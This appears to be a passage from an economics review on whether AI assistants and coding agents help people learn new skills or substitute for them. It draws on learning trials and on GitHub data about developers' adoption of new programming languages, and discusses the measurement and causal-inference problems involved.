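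The Middlebury trial shows a similar pattern among students who chose for themselves how to use AI. Of the AI users, 61 percent worked with the tool, mainly by asking it to explain concepts, and they kept a gain of about 0.24 standard deviations on the test a week later. Another 9 percent had it do the work. Graders rated these students' first essays 1.5 standard deviations above the control group's, but their unaided essays a week later were slightly worse than the control group's. Only about six people had the tool do the work, so the size of the fall is unreliable, though a fall is what one would expect.

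Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, investigated which aspects of using AI affect learning. They had 124 adults solve puzzles by putting six objects in the right order. After a first round without help, some participants could reveal where one object belonged for a penalty, randomly set at 0.1 or 0.18 points, compared with one point for a solved puzzle. Everyone then did a final round without help.

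After Wu and colleagues accounted for initial ability, how often people asked for help made no difference to how much they improved, but how long they worked on a puzzle before asking did. In the fitted model, spending one more of the 20 minutes with AI on independent work was associated with 1.5 percent higher accuracy in the final round and 2.5 percent faster answers. Someone who thinks hard and then asks for three hints may learn more than someone who asks for one hint immediately.

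However, people who worked longer alone may already have been keener or quicker to learn. The randomised part of the experiment gives weaker support. Between the first and last rounds, people without AI improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, those with expensive help by 1.66 and those with cheap help by 1.32. The difference between no help and cheap help was significant only at a lenient threshold. The "AI" was also a simulation that revealed correct positions without explaining them, so it could save people work but could hardly teach them.

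### Years of practice on Codeforces

Yao's study followed people for much longer than any of these experiments did. He collected records from 2018 to 2025 for 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise on puzzles and compete in rated contests. The records don't show who used AI, so Yao looked for signs of it in how people practised: solving more problems on the first attempt, making fewer attempts per problem, and less often resubmitting quickly after a failure.

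Among users who had not reached the finals of the two main international programming competitions, those whose practice showed more signs of AI use after the release of ChatGPT improved less. Users one standard deviation higher on these signs gained about 18 fewer rating points, a difference equal to roughly 6 percent of the average gain. Among finalists, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant.

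The finals take place in person and without AI, as do many of the qualifying rounds. Among finalists in the university competition who started competing on Codeforces after mid-2021, when GitHub released Copilot in preview, a larger shift towards AI-like practice was associated with higher team scores. This result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.055). Yao's explanation is that people who use AI to practise better tend to get through qualifying rounds that ban it, while people who use it in place of practice tend not to.

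The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. A user who switched to easier problems would also solve more of them on the first attempt and might also improve more slowly. If AI was the main cause, practice habits should have shifted cleanly when Copilot or ChatGPT came out, and they didn't. On the other hand, Codeforces contests are unsupervised. If heavy AI users also had help in the contests, their ratings would overstate their skill, and the true loss would be larger than 18 points.

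Yao also gives the incentive argument a hopeful side. In his model, a learner makes the effort to practise if

V × P − κ > 0

where V is the value of a credential that she can only earn without AI, P is her chance of earning it if she practises, and κ is the cost of the effort. Someone who doesn't practise has no chance. The Python developer, who saw only $10,000 of extra value in knowing Rust, would see more if her employer offered a promotion worth $20,000 to anyone who passed a Rust test without AI. With a 50 percent chance of passing if she studied and none otherwise, the test would add $10,000, and learning at a cost of $12,000 would be worthwhile.

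Yao can't tell whether the competitions motivated people to practise properly or just selected those who would have done so anyway. If an employer introduced such a test, it would make staff more skilled in the first case but only show which staff were already skilled in the second.

### The stock-formation gap

These questions would be easier to settle if the companies that run AI services could see their users learning. They have enormous amounts of usage data, but it shows much more about how people apply skill they already have (the stock) than about how they acquire new skill (its formation). Fan calls this the stock-formation gap.

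Fan's main example is the Anthropic Economic Index, which draws on more than four million conversations with the company's assistant. It classifies about 57 percent of use as collaboration between the person and the AI and 43 percent as automation. The share of use classified as collaboration doesn't show how much people are learning. A Rust specialist and a Python developer who each refine a Rust program with the assistant would both count as collaborating, though only the Python developer has much Rust to learn. The data also don't show what either could do the next day without the assistant.

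To measure learning, one needs the change in what a person can do unaided:

ΔK = K₁ − K₀

where K₀ is her unaided ability before a period of using AI and K₁ is her unaided ability afterwards. Usage data, like records of finished work, show only what she produced in between. That can improve a great deal even if ΔK is zero or negative.

The people in these data also tend to work in fields that require a lot of education. Fan compared recorded AI use across 670 American occupations and found average exposure of 12 to 13 percent in those that usually require a degree, and less than 1 percent in those that require little preparation. But as Fan points out, the data don't show whether the users were experts in what they were asking about. A lawyer, for example, may be trying to learn statistics.

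Fan proposes asking students for permission to link their AI conversations to their results on tests taken without AI. Students would take these tests soon after studying a topic and again later, and some of the problems would be new to them. Fan suggests planning for effects of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, which would require thousands of participants instead of the hundred or so in many of these trials. AI companies already offer learning modes meant to guide people instead of giving them answers, but Fan found no published evaluation of whether people learn more with them.

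### Why the trials disagree

The studies disagree partly because their participants had different goals. Contractor and Reyes told their students that the main task was to learn, and based part of their pay on performance. Shen and Tamkin paid a flat $150 and told participants to finish as fast as they could. Some participants will avoid effort whatever the instructions are. In two early pilots, between 25 and 35 percent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

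The kind of knowledge tested may matter as much. The Middlebury tests covered facts and concepts, which people can learn from a good explanation. Debugging is more of a practical skill, and the developers without AI seem to have learned it by making mistakes. Someone might therefore learn Rust's ownership rules from a chat assistant and still be unable to find the line of code that breaks them.

At Middlebury, AI users were still ahead after a week, but their gain had already shrunk and might not last over a longer delay. Fan describes an experiment by Barcaui in which 120 students studied either with unrestricted access to a chatbot or by traditional means. On a surprise test 45 days later, the chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower. The two trials differed in too many ways to show that the longer delay was responsible.

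What people already know also seems to affect how much of their improvement they keep when they stop using AI. Autor and colleagues ran a three-month trial with 133 patent lawyers at 11 firms, some of whom received an AI drafting tool. The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026) reports that in a final task without AI, lawyers who had used the tool scored 0.32 standard deviations higher on average than those who had not. Senior lawyers accounted for most of this difference, with a gain of 0.45 standard deviations. Junior lawyers had gained the most while they had the tool, but Yao notes that they showed no average gain without it. Compared with the control group, more of them did well and more did badly. The researchers think the tool helped some juniors learn faster and replaced learning for others.

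This is what Cohen and Levinthal would predict, since the senior lawyers had more knowledge to connect the tool's suggestions to. It is discouraging for outsiders, who know less about a field than its juniors do. But prior knowledge isn't always necessary, since the Middlebury students knew very little about their topics and still learned more with AI. In *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) gave 1,174 adults a business problem with or without AI, then a follow-up exercise without it. Contractor and Reyes note that people with less education kept some of their gains in the follow-up, although the gap between them and more educated people remained.

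Most of these conditions are unfavorable for a Python developer who has to deliver a Rust program by Friday. She only wants the program, and an agent can write it without her understanding it. She is better placed to learn Rust if she plans to keep working in it, tries each problem before asking for help, and has the agent explain what it changed. No trial described here followed outsiders who used agents in a new field for months and then tested them without AI, so any estimate of how much difference those habits would make over a year is still largely a guess.

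## How skill substitution would show in records of people's work

Most of the trials lasted hours or days, and researchers chose the tasks. Records of ordinary work can cover years and include people's own decisions about whether to enter an unfamiliar field. A panel, which follows the same workers over time, can show when a Python developer delivered her first Rust project, whether she delivered a second, and what happened to her Python work meanwhile. But unless she loses access to AI, the panel shows only her production frontier, meaning what she can produce with AI's help.

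The table lists what such a panel should show if AI supplies domain knowledge, if it mainly helps people learn faster, or if it is of little use to people who don't already have the knowledge.

| | AI supplies the knowledge | AI speeds up learning | AI needs a knowledgeable user |
|---|---|---|---|
| First uses of a domain | Jump when workers get AI, then fade | Rise gradually | Change little |
| Breadth of work | Rises quickly | Rises later | Stays flat, or narrows |
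| Distance of moves | Longer than before | Short at first | Short |
| Specialists or generalists | Specialists move most | Generalists move most | Generalists move most |
| Strong or weak workers | Those with high general ability | Those who practise | Those strong in a related field |
| Quality in the new domain | Close to insiders' where checking is cheap | Starts low and improves | Falls as distance grows |
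| Persistence | Lasts while AI and projects do | Lasts | Workers try the domain and leave |
| If AI is withdrawn | Work in the new domain falls sharply | Much of it continues | Little changes |

The delegation model predicts that specialists will move into unfamiliar fields most, while Cohen and Levinthal's argument suggests that generalists will. The prediction about strong workers is less useful for distinguishing the two views, because both sides expect strong workers to benefit.

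An increase in first uses of a skill could mean that AI is doing the work for people or that it is teaching them to do it. The clearest way to tell is to take the AI away and see whether they can still do the work.

### Measuring a portfolio

The simplest measure is active domains, the number of domains a worker uses in a given month. First uses are the number of those domains she has never used before, and domains ever used is the running total of different domains she has worked in. Suppose a developer who has only ever used Python works in Python in January, in Python and Rust in February, and in Python again in March. Her active domains are 1, 2 and 1, her first uses are 0, 1 and 0, and her domains ever used are 1, 2 and 2.

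All three measures count a single small Rust file as much as a month of Rust. Shannon entropy also takes account of how evenly she divides her work:

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of her work in domain k. Quispe and Xu use shares of the files a developer changed, but shares of hours or earnings would work too. A developer who works only in Python has an entropy of 0. With 90 percent Python and 10 percent Rust, it is

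−(0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) = 0.33

The entropy of a programmer's language shares is 0.33 if she splits her work 90–10 between two languages, and 0.90 if she splits it 60–30–10 among three. These are the values she would have if she divided her work equally among about 1.4 and 2.5 languages. If she had 99 files in one language and added one in Rust, her entropy would rise only from 0 to 0.06. Moving from a 90–10 split to an even one would raise it from 0.33 to 0.69 without any new language, so entropy on its own is a poor measure of entry into unfamiliar fields.

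Unlike these measures, distance-weighted moves distinguish short moves from long ones. They add up the knowledge distance between each domain a worker uses for the first time and the nearest domain the worker already knew. If the developer starts using a similar programming language (distance 0.2) and takes on bookkeeping (0.9), her total is 1.1 and her average is 0.55. The total can rise just because she makes more moves, so the average is the better test of whether AI lets people move further.

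### Why first uses fade while the total grows

The delegation model predicts that first uses will jump and then fade as fewer domains remain to try. How fast the effect fades also depends on what people would have done without AI. Suppose that a developer has five unfamiliar languages left. Without AI she has a 2 percent chance each month of starting to use any one of them, and with AI she has a 6 percent chance. In the first month she starts 5 × 0.06 = 0.30 languages on average instead of 5 × 0.02 = 0.10. By month twelve the difference is much smaller:

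5 × 0.06 × 0.94¹¹ − 5 × 0.02 × 0.98¹¹ = 0.07

The gap in the number of languages she has ever used keeps growing and reaches 5 × (0.98¹² − 0.94¹²), or about 1.5, after twelve months.

| Month | First uses without AI | First uses with AI | Extra first uses | Gap in languages ever used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 1.0 |
| 12 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 1.5 |
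| 24 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 1.9 |

From month 28, the developer would start fewer new languages with AI than without it, and the gap in the total number of languages started would begin to close. Quispe and Xu's proof that this gap keeps growing therefore holds only if people without AI have not yet begun to catch up.

The total can never fall, so it can't show whether a developer who tried Rust once ever used it again. Checking that requires tracking her active domains.

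### Difference-in-differences and event studies

First uses could rise after people get AI for reasons unrelated to AI. The usual way to account for this is difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change among people who did not get AI from the change among those who did. If developers with a new agent go from 0.3 first uses a month to 0.8, and similar developers without it go from 0.3 to 0.4, the estimated effect is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 first uses a month.

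Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, set out the two assumptions behind this comparison. The first, parallel trends, is that without AI both groups would have changed by the same amount on average, even if they started at different levels. The second, no anticipation, is that AI has no effect before it arrives. A developer who expects to get an agent in June might violate this second assumption by putting off a Rust project in May, which would make May look too low and June too high.

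The parallel-trends assumption can hold for amounts but not for percentages, or the reverse. Suppose specialists average 0.2 first uses a month and generalists 0.4, and a new fashion in software doubles both. The generalists' first uses then rise by 0.2 more than the specialists'. If only the generalists had AI, researchers comparing amounts would wrongly attribute that extra 0.2 to AI, while researchers comparing percentages would correctly find no effect. This matters here because the groups researchers most want to compare start with very different portfolios.

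An event study repeats the comparison for each month before and after the worker gets AI. If the two groups followed similar trends until the worker got AI and then diverged, that is stronger evidence of an effect. It isn't proof, because tests for earlier differences in trend often miss real ones, as Roth and colleagues note.

When people get AI at different times, the standard calculation may also use early adopters as a comparison group for late ones. Suppose late adopters' first uses rise by 0.2 when they get AI, while early adopters' first uses fall by 0.1. The calculation would count the early adopters' fall as part of the effect and give 0.3. The newer methods avoid this by comparing adopters only with people who have not adopted yet. In Quispe and Xu's data, those people already had access to ChatGPT and Copilot, so the comparison measures what an agent adds to a chat assistant, not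 what AI adds to working alone.

Better arithmetic doesn't help if adopters were already following a different trend from non-adopters. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, linked GitHub's records of which firms bought Copilot to employment data for 5,414 firms. When they aligned the firms by adoption date, adoption was associated with a 5.1 percent fall in technical hiring but a 1.8 percent rise in the number of technical staff. Firms that later adopted Copilot had hired unusually heavily in 2021, and by the time they bought it, their hiring was already slowing but they still had the larger workforce. A researcher could have used the same firms to report that AI destroys jobs or that it creates them. Records of first uses and domains ever used could mislead in the same way if adopters had been trying new fields unusually fast before they got AI.

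### What can look like substitution

The hardest alternative explanation to rule out is that a new project prompted both the adoption of AI and the move into a new field. Suppose a client asks the Python developer for a Rust program, and she installs an agent that week because she doesn't know Rust. An event study would show no unusual trend beforehand and a sharp jump on adoption, as substitution also predicts. But the agent caused her move into Rust only if she wouldn't have taken the project without it, and the record would look the same either way.

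Quispe and Xu regard this as the main threat to their study, and they note that developers' activity rises in the month before their first recorded use of Claude Code. Developers may have been trying the agent before they published anything made with it, or they may have been starting a project. A single project introduces its languages only once, so it would be a weaker explanation if developers kept taking up new languages for longer. But someone who has just changed jobs may start several projects.

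First uses can also rise because people do more work of every kind. If 5 percent of a developer's projects involve a new language, going from four to eight projects a month raises her first uses from 0.2 to 0.4 a month, even though she is no more inclined to leave her field. Dividing first uses by the number of projects removes this effect, but it may remove too much, because an agent that makes unfamiliar projects feasible will also increase the number of projects. It is safer to report both the number of first uses and their share of projects, and to compare adopters with people who were equally active before adoption.

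People may change fields because demand for their old work has fallen, even if AI hasn't made the new field easier to enter. Among the firms in Raymond and Dillon's sample that never adopted Copilot, average hiring fell from 2.7 percent of staff a month in January 2022 to 1.8 percent in December 2024. Technical hiring across the sample began to fall in March 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Suppose a programmer took up bookkeeping in 2023 because she couldn't find programming work. If the record showed only her first use of a new job category, her move would look like skill substitution. Even if AI had caused the fall in demand, she would have moved because her old skills had lost value, not because AI had supplied new ones. Her pay and the amount of programming she still did would help to distinguish this kind of move from skill substitution.

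The record may also mix a developer's own work with the AI's. Claude Code adds a line naming Claude as co-author to each commit, the unit in which developers save changes to code, so researchers can exclude those commits. Whether they should depends on whether they want to measure what developers can do alone or what they can do with AI. Even code without the line doesn't prove the developer's skill, since the developer may have deleted the line or pasted in code from a chat window. Some first uses of a language may also be trivial, for example if the agent adds a short script to run its tests.

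When records cover only a short period, old skills can look new. Quispe and Xu's records start in January 2024, so if a developer last used a language in 2023, her return to it counts as a first use. Suppose she knows a language well but has only a 3 percent chance of using it in any month. The chance that it never appears in fifteen months of records is 0.97¹⁵, or 63 percent. With five years of records, it would be 16 percent. These errors cancel out in a comparison if both groups return to old languages at the same rate. But the rates might differ, because an agent probably also makes it easier to return to a half-forgotten language, which is a much smaller achievement than starting to work in an unfamiliar one.

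### Designs that could separate them

Randomly assigning access to AI would deal with most of these problems, since new projects and falling demand would affect both groups equally. The experiment would have to run for months in ordinary work. It would also have to let people choose their projects, because assigning everyone a Rust task can show whether they can do it but not whether they would have taken it on.

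Recruiting people for such an experiment has become difficult. When METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, began a new trial of developers' productivity in August 2025, many more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. It thinks the refusals probably made its estimate of the speedup too low. Developers who depend on an agent for unfamiliar languages may be especially reluctant to risk having to work without it, and they are the people a study of substitution most needs. An experiment could instead let everyone keep their current tools and randomly offer some people a better agent or training in its use. Fan suggests similar experiments with students that would randomly vary the tool's default settings or encourage some students to use it.

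A rollout can approximate random assignment if workers don't choose when they get the tool. *Generative AI at Work* studied the staggered introduction of an AI assistant to 5,172 customer-support staff. Raymond and Dillon used the dates when firms were due to review their GitHub contracts. The firms had set these dates before Copilot for businesses went on sale. In each month before their review, about 4 percent of firms without Copilot adopted it. This rate didn't rise as the review approached, but it jumped in the month of the review. A year after their review, firms were about 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs.

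The same dates could be used to study first uses. If developers at reviewed firms started 0.04 more new languages a month than developers at firms still waiting, Copilot's effect would be about 0.04 ÷ 0.20 = 0.2 new languages a month for developers at firms that adopted it because of the review. This assumes that a review affects developers' use of new languages only through Copilot. The study would also test a chat assistant, because Copilot consisted mainly of code completion and chat during the period studied.

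Employers can also vary how much people use AI. *When Less Is More* (2026) studies a firm that required employees to make 200 queries to an AI assistant and later lowered the target to 100, with branches switching at different times. Employees in branches that had not yet switched could hear about the lower target and reduce their queries early, which would make the effect of the change look smaller. The effect of AI agents on first uses of a programming language could also look smaller if developers without an agent got Rust code from colleagues who had one.

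Bans show what happens when people lose AI they already use. Italy banned ChatGPT from March 31 to April 28, 2023. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) compared GitHub users in Italy with users in France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. Developers did not choose when they lost access, so new projects can't easily explain a change in the languages they used. The study counts a language as new only if the developer had not used it in any earlier public project since joining GitHub, which largely avoids the problem of short histories.

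The length of the window matters. Kreitmeir and Raschky studied the same ban by comparing the four days before and after it began. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), they found that less experienced developers worked faster without ChatGPT, whereas Bonabi and colleagues found that these developers gained the most from having it. In the first few days, a developer could still be publishing code that ChatGPT had helped her write before the ban. With a four-week window, the problem is that she could wait for the ban to end before starting in Rust.

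The study covers 88,022 developers, but only Italy lost access to ChatGPT, so anything else that affected Italian developers that April could distort the result. Some may also have reached ChatGPT through a VPN or switched to another tool, although Bonabi and colleagues argue that this made little difference. They also call a developer's first use of a language "skill acquisition". If first uses fall during a ban, that shows ChatGPT had been helping people start using new languages, but not that they had learned the ones they started before the ban.

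To find that out, one would check whether they kept working in those languages without it. Outages offer a similar test over hours instead of weeks. During outages at the customer-support firm, staff who had been using the assistant still outperformed people who had never used it, according to *The Economics of Generative AI*, from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. This is better evidence of learning than the before-and-after comparison at the same firm, though it still depends on the two groups being alike.

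An outage is too short for researchers to observe much entry into new fields, since a developer who starts 0.3 new languages a month starts about 0.01 a day. Large outages also affect users everywhere at once, as did the November 2025 failure at the network company Cloudflare that disrupted ChatGPT (*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, 2026). The natural comparison group is then people who weren't using ChatGPT, who differ from its users in other ways.

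The most direct way to measure both frontiers is to extend Fan's proposal for students to workers, linking their work records to their scores on tests taken without AI. The developer would take a Rust test before she got the agent and another some months later. The test has to match the work. Fan compared 181 students' scores on assignments done with AI available and on supervised exams without it, but the two differed in format, timing and stakes, so Fan couldn't attribute the gap to AI. Fan would also keep the linked records from anyone who grades the students. Workers would need similar protection from their employers, or those with the most to hide would refuse to take part.

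Fan would count it as evidence of harm if people who delegated more did worse on the later tests, the effect grew with the amount of delegation, and a randomised experiment produced the same result. The comparison could be simpler for outsiders to a field. Suppose an employer randomly gave agents to half of its Python developers. If those with agents delivered more Rust code than their colleagues but scored no better on the Rust test, the agents would have extended their production frontier but not their skill frontier.

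## Programming languages and libraries

The most direct evidence on whether developers try new languages and libraries with AI comes from GitHub's public records. The early studies cover chat assistants, including code completion, and a newer one covers an agent. In each study, developers with better access to AI, or heavier use of it, worked with more languages or libraries. It is much less clear whether AI was the reason, or whether they could deliver acceptable work in the languages or libraries they had taken up.

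### Free Copilot for open-source maintainers

GitHub gives maintainers of popular open-source projects free access to Copilot. It ranks the projects by a secret formula, and maintainers qualify if their highest-ranked project makes the cutoff. In *Generative AI and the Nature of Work*, Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues (2024) used data from July 2022 to July 2023 to compare about 5,500 maintainers whose highest-ranked project was within 100 places of the cutoff. In this regression discontinuity design, maintainers just above and just below the cutoff should be much alike apart from the free access, so a jump in an outcome at the cutoff suggests that access made a difference.

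Eligible maintainers had encountered more programming languages, but the size of the increase is uncertain. The paper's text gives 21.79 percent, which matches neither estimate in its results. One estimate is 1.75 more languages on a baseline of 9.2, or 19.0 percent. The other, which adjusts for account age, followers and similar traits, is 1.15 more on a baseline of 5.1, or 22.5 percent. The 5.1 appears to be the regression's constant, which describes a hypothetical developer with a new account and no followers. Measured against the 9.2 baseline, 1.15 more languages is an increase of about 12 percent.

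Even that is suspiciously large, because few of these people used Copilot. Free access raised the share who ever tried it from 10 to 16 percent. If only the extra 6 percent changed their behaviour, each must have encountered 19 to 29 more languages. If all 16 percent did, each must still have encountered 7 to 11 more, which is hard to believe of a tool that completes lines of code.

Maintainers on the two sides of the cutoff may therefore have differed in other ways. Hoffmann and colleagues' main result was that eligible maintainers devoted 5.4 percentage points more of their activity to coding. When they instead compared changes in the same developers before and after Copilot's launch, the increase was only 0.4 points, or 0.8 with controls. They don't report this comparison for languages. Their standard errors also don't appear to account for repeated weekly observations of the same developer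 (as many as 52), so the estimates are probably less precise than they look.

Hoffmann and colleagues counted the languages a developer had been "exposed to" but did not observe the code anyone wrote, so the measure is loose. Eligible maintainers also engaged with about 15 more projects that were new to them, and someone who looks into more projects will encounter more languages. Eastwood reports in *Generative AI changes how employees spend their time* that Frank Nagle, one of the researchers, described the result as "low-cost experimentation", which seems fair. The result is far from showing that a Python developer with Copilot could deliver a Rust program.

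### New libraries in Python

Developers can also enter a new field by learning a new library in a language they already use. For example, a data analyst who uses the Python library NumPy for numerical work moves into web development when they start building websites with Django, which is also written in Python.

Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions and applied it to the work of about 200,000 GitHub developers. They estimated that AI wrote 30 percent of American developers' functions by the end of 2024. They also compared the same developers between quarters when they used more AI and less. Using AI for 30 percent of functions was associated with 2.2 percent more new libraries and 3.5 percent more new combinations of libraries.

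These effects are small. A developer who would otherwise have taken up 50 new libraries would take up 51. Commits rose by 2.4 percent over the same range of AI use, so developers took up about as many new libraries per commit as before. Daniotti and colleagues say that their design "is not optimized for identifying causal effects". A developer who starts a project with an unfamiliar library may use AI more that quarter because the library is unfamiliar. However, their tests suggest that the classifier's mistakes make the estimates too low.

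The version published in *Science*, by Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), covers 160,097 developers and puts the increase in output at 3.6 percent. Experienced developers produced more and expanded more readily into new areas of software, while early-career developers showed no significant benefit. *AI is already writing almost one third of new software code*, a summary from the researchers' institute, the Complexity Science Hub, reports that first uses of libraries increased only among senior developers.

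Lack of use doesn't explain the difference, since in the earlier version AI wrote 41 percent of the code of people who had just joined GitHub, compared with 28 percent for its longest-standing users. General ability seems a more likely explanation. A senior developer probably knows what a web framework should do before she has used Django, and can tell when the AI has misused it.

### Four weeks without ChatGPT

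Italy's ban on ChatGPT gives better evidence of causation. Bonabi and colleagues estimate that Italian developers started using 8.4 percent fewer new languages during the four weeks of the ban than they would have otherwise. The result is significant only at the lenient 10 percent level, and the data are compatible with a change between a 17 percent fall and a 1 percent rise. After the ban ended, developers took up new languages at about the same rate as before it.

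The fall doesn't seem to come from developers starting fewer projects, since the study appears to count new languages project by project. There is also no sign that developers made up for the loss with Copilot. If they had, the fall should have been smaller in languages that Copilot fully supported, but it was larger, at 16.2 percent compared with 8.7 percent in the others.

The effect varied with experience, which Bonabi and colleagues measured by time on GitHub. During the ban, adoption of new languages fell by 15.2 percent among the middle half of users. It rose by 4.8 percent among the newest quarter and fell by 10.9 percent among the longest-standing quarter, but neither change was statistically significant. The estimate for the longest-standing users is imprecise, and their true decline could have been larger than the middle group's, so the results don't show that veterans had no use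 for ChatGPT. The results do suggest that beginners, who lost the most output during the ban, had not been using ChatGPT to take up new languages.

Among the middle group, the effect also depended on the kind of language. First uses of systems languages such as Rust, C and C++ fell by about half. First uses of specialised languages such as Solidity, a language for blockchain contracts, fell by 64.5 percent. First uses of general-purpose languages such as Java and Python did not change significantly. Bonabi and colleagues think ChatGPT had been helping most where documentation was poor or error messages were hard to understand, citing Rust's borrow checker as an example.

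The evidence for this is weak, though it would fit the Python developer's situation well. People start using a systems language so rarely that a few decisions can change the percentage a lot, and Bonabi and colleagues advise against relying on the exact effect sizes. When they included developers of all experience levels, only the fall in specialised languages remained significant, at 29.8 percent.

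### What happened when developers adopted Claude Code

Quispe and Xu studied a much larger change, the move from chat assistants to an agent. They followed 5,346 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and dated each developer's adoption of Claude Code by the first public commit that named Claude as co-author. Between April and September 2025, 2,813 of them adopted it. The other 2,533 adopted it between October 2025 and January 2026 and served as the comparison group until then.

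Quispe and Xu used GitHub's rules to assign a language to each file a developer changed, 57 million in all. They left out text, data and markup files. Earlier studies often labeled every commit with the main language of its project, which counts a developer's Python contribution to a mostly TypeScript project as TypeScript.

The table shows monthly averages for the earlier adopters before they adopted Claude Code, and the estimated change afterwards.

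| | Before adoption | Month of adoption | One month later | Two months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active languages | 0.90 | +2.53 | +1.23 | +0.69 |
| First uses | 0.31 | +1.19 | +0.13 | −0.02 |
| Entropy of languages | 0.15 | +0.38 | +0.19 | +0.10 |
| Languages ever used | 3.06 | +1.60 | +1.89 | +2.07 |
| Commits | 10.7 | +35.1 | +21.0 | +12.1 |

The rise in active languages shrinks towards zero in the second half of the first year, but those later estimates include few developers. The number of developers falls from 2,813 at two months to 680 at five and 37 at seven.

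The total number of languages ever used keeps growing, as the delegation model predicts. But even before they had Claude Code, the earlier adopters were adding languages faster than the later ones. Quispe and Xu therefore treat this growth as descriptive and rely on the other measures, which followed similar trends in both groups for a year before adoption.

### How much of the jump is a return to work

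The figure of 0.90 active languages is an average over all months, counting those in which a developer published nothing as zero. In months when these developers used any programming language, they used 2.9 on average, so they must have used at least one in only about 31 percent of months (0.90 ÷ 2.9).

Quispe and Xu date adoption by a public commit, so the month of adoption always includes some programming work. Part of the jump from 0.90 must therefore come from comparing a month with work to an average made up largely of months without any. Dividing the earlier averages by 0.31 gives a rough estimate of the average for a month with programming work.

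| | Average month before adoption | Month with programming work before adoption | Month of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active languages | 0.90 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| First uses | 0.31 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Entropy of languages | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.53 |

In this comparison, the developers used an average of about 0.5 more languages in the month of adoption than in an ordinary working month, and they spread their work across languages only slightly more evenly.

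The table probably understates the change. Nearly every language a developer uses at the start of their record counts as a first use, which inflates the earlier figure of 1.0. Some developers may also have used no programming language in the month of adoption, in which case the average among those who did would be above 3.4. Still, "two and a half more languages" poorly describes the agent's effect on someone who was already programming that month.

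Better evidence comes from developers who had been active in at least half of the months before adoption. Their active languages rose by 2.09 and their first uses by 0.68. If they too used about 2.9 languages in each month they worked, going from working in half the months to working in all of them would add at most about 1.45 languages, leaving at least 0.64 of the rise in active languages unexplained. But regular developers may well use more than 2.9 languages a month, in which case the unexplained part would be smaller.

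Quispe and Xu also tried to account for activity directly by comparing developers who had made similar numbers of commits and worked on similar numbers of projects before adoption. This left the estimate at 2.53, but it doesn't adjust for how active developers were in the month of adoption, which is the main difficulty. The number of languages per commit rose that month and returned to its earlier level the next, so Quispe and Xu conclude that the longer-lasting increase comes from developers doing more work across more languages. Months without commits count as zero here too.

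### Counting the agent's own work

Another worry is that a developer's first commit with Claude both marks the adoption and adds to the outcome. About 77 percent of these commits changed a file in some programming language. If the first one contained Rust, Rust would appear in the developer's record in the same month to which Quispe and Xu date the adoption.

To deal with this, they removed every language in a developer's first Claude commit from her whole record. Separately, they removed every commit that names Claude.

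| | Active languages, month of adoption | One month later | Two months later | First uses, month of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All work | +2.53 | +1.23 | +0.69 | +1.19 |
| Without the first Claude commit's languages | +1.58 | +0.90 | +0.55 | +0.81 |
| Without any commits that name Claude | +1.66 | +0.69 | +0.29 | +0.72 |

Much of the increase remains after both checks, so it isn't just a count of what the agent wrote. But removing the first commit's languages doesn't remove other languages used in the same project. A new web service may need TypeScript, SQL and a shell script, and only one of them might appear in the first commit. GitHub also counts files that only build or set up a project, such as Makefiles, as programming languages, so a developer can gain a language without writing any of the program itself.

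The results without Claude's commits are harder to interpret. The share of the rise in active languages that remains falls from 66 percent in the month of adoption to 56 percent a month later and 41 percent a month after that. Quispe and Xu suggest that developers were editing and extending the agent's output, and perhaps learning from it. If learning were the main reason, though, the remaining share should grow as people learn.

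Commits without Claude's name also rose by about 18 in the month of adoption, so these developers were busier in general. Some of that work may also have involved AI, since code completion from Copilot or Cursor leaves no trace in a commit. Quispe and Xu excluded 214 developers whose commits named another agent before they adopted Claude Code. Including them changes the main estimate only to 2.46, but the study could not exclude developers whose earlier use of another agent left no trace. Those developers would have had less to gain from Claude Code, which would make its effect look smaller.

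### Whether a new project explains the rest

To test for accidents of timing, Quispe and Xu gave every developer a false adoption date twelve months before the real one. Active languages changed by 0.003 and first uses by −0.019, both indistinguishable from zero, so their method doesn't produce jumps at arbitrary dates. But an arbitrary date, unlike a real adoption date, may fall in a month when the developer published nothing and started no project. A harder test would use months with such activity, for example the month each developer first committed to some earlier project.

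None of these checks can rule out that a new project prompted both the adoption and the new language, so Quispe and Xu call their estimates associations. But they think a single project doesn't fully explain the results, because the number of active languages stays high for months and the total keeps growing.

This argument has three weaknesses. A single three-month project would keep the number of active languages high for three months. The two groups already differed on the growing total before adoption. The extra first uses, the best sign of entry into unfamiliar languages, fall by almost 90 percent after one month and are gone after two.

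The delegation model predicts that first uses will decline, but more slowly than this. In the earlier example, a specialist's first uses fell from 1.8 in the first month to 1.6 in the second. For first uses to fall by 90 percent in a month, developers would need to have already tried nearly all the languages they would ever want to use.

A backlog would explain the pattern better. Developers may have had one or two ideas that they couldn't carry out in an unfamiliar language until they had the agent, which would be skill substitution. But the same pattern would appear if developers adopted the agent because they had a new project, or if they were returning to public work after several quiet months. Quispe and Xu suggest using price changes or regional rollouts of the free version, which would give some people the agent for reasons unrelated to their projects.

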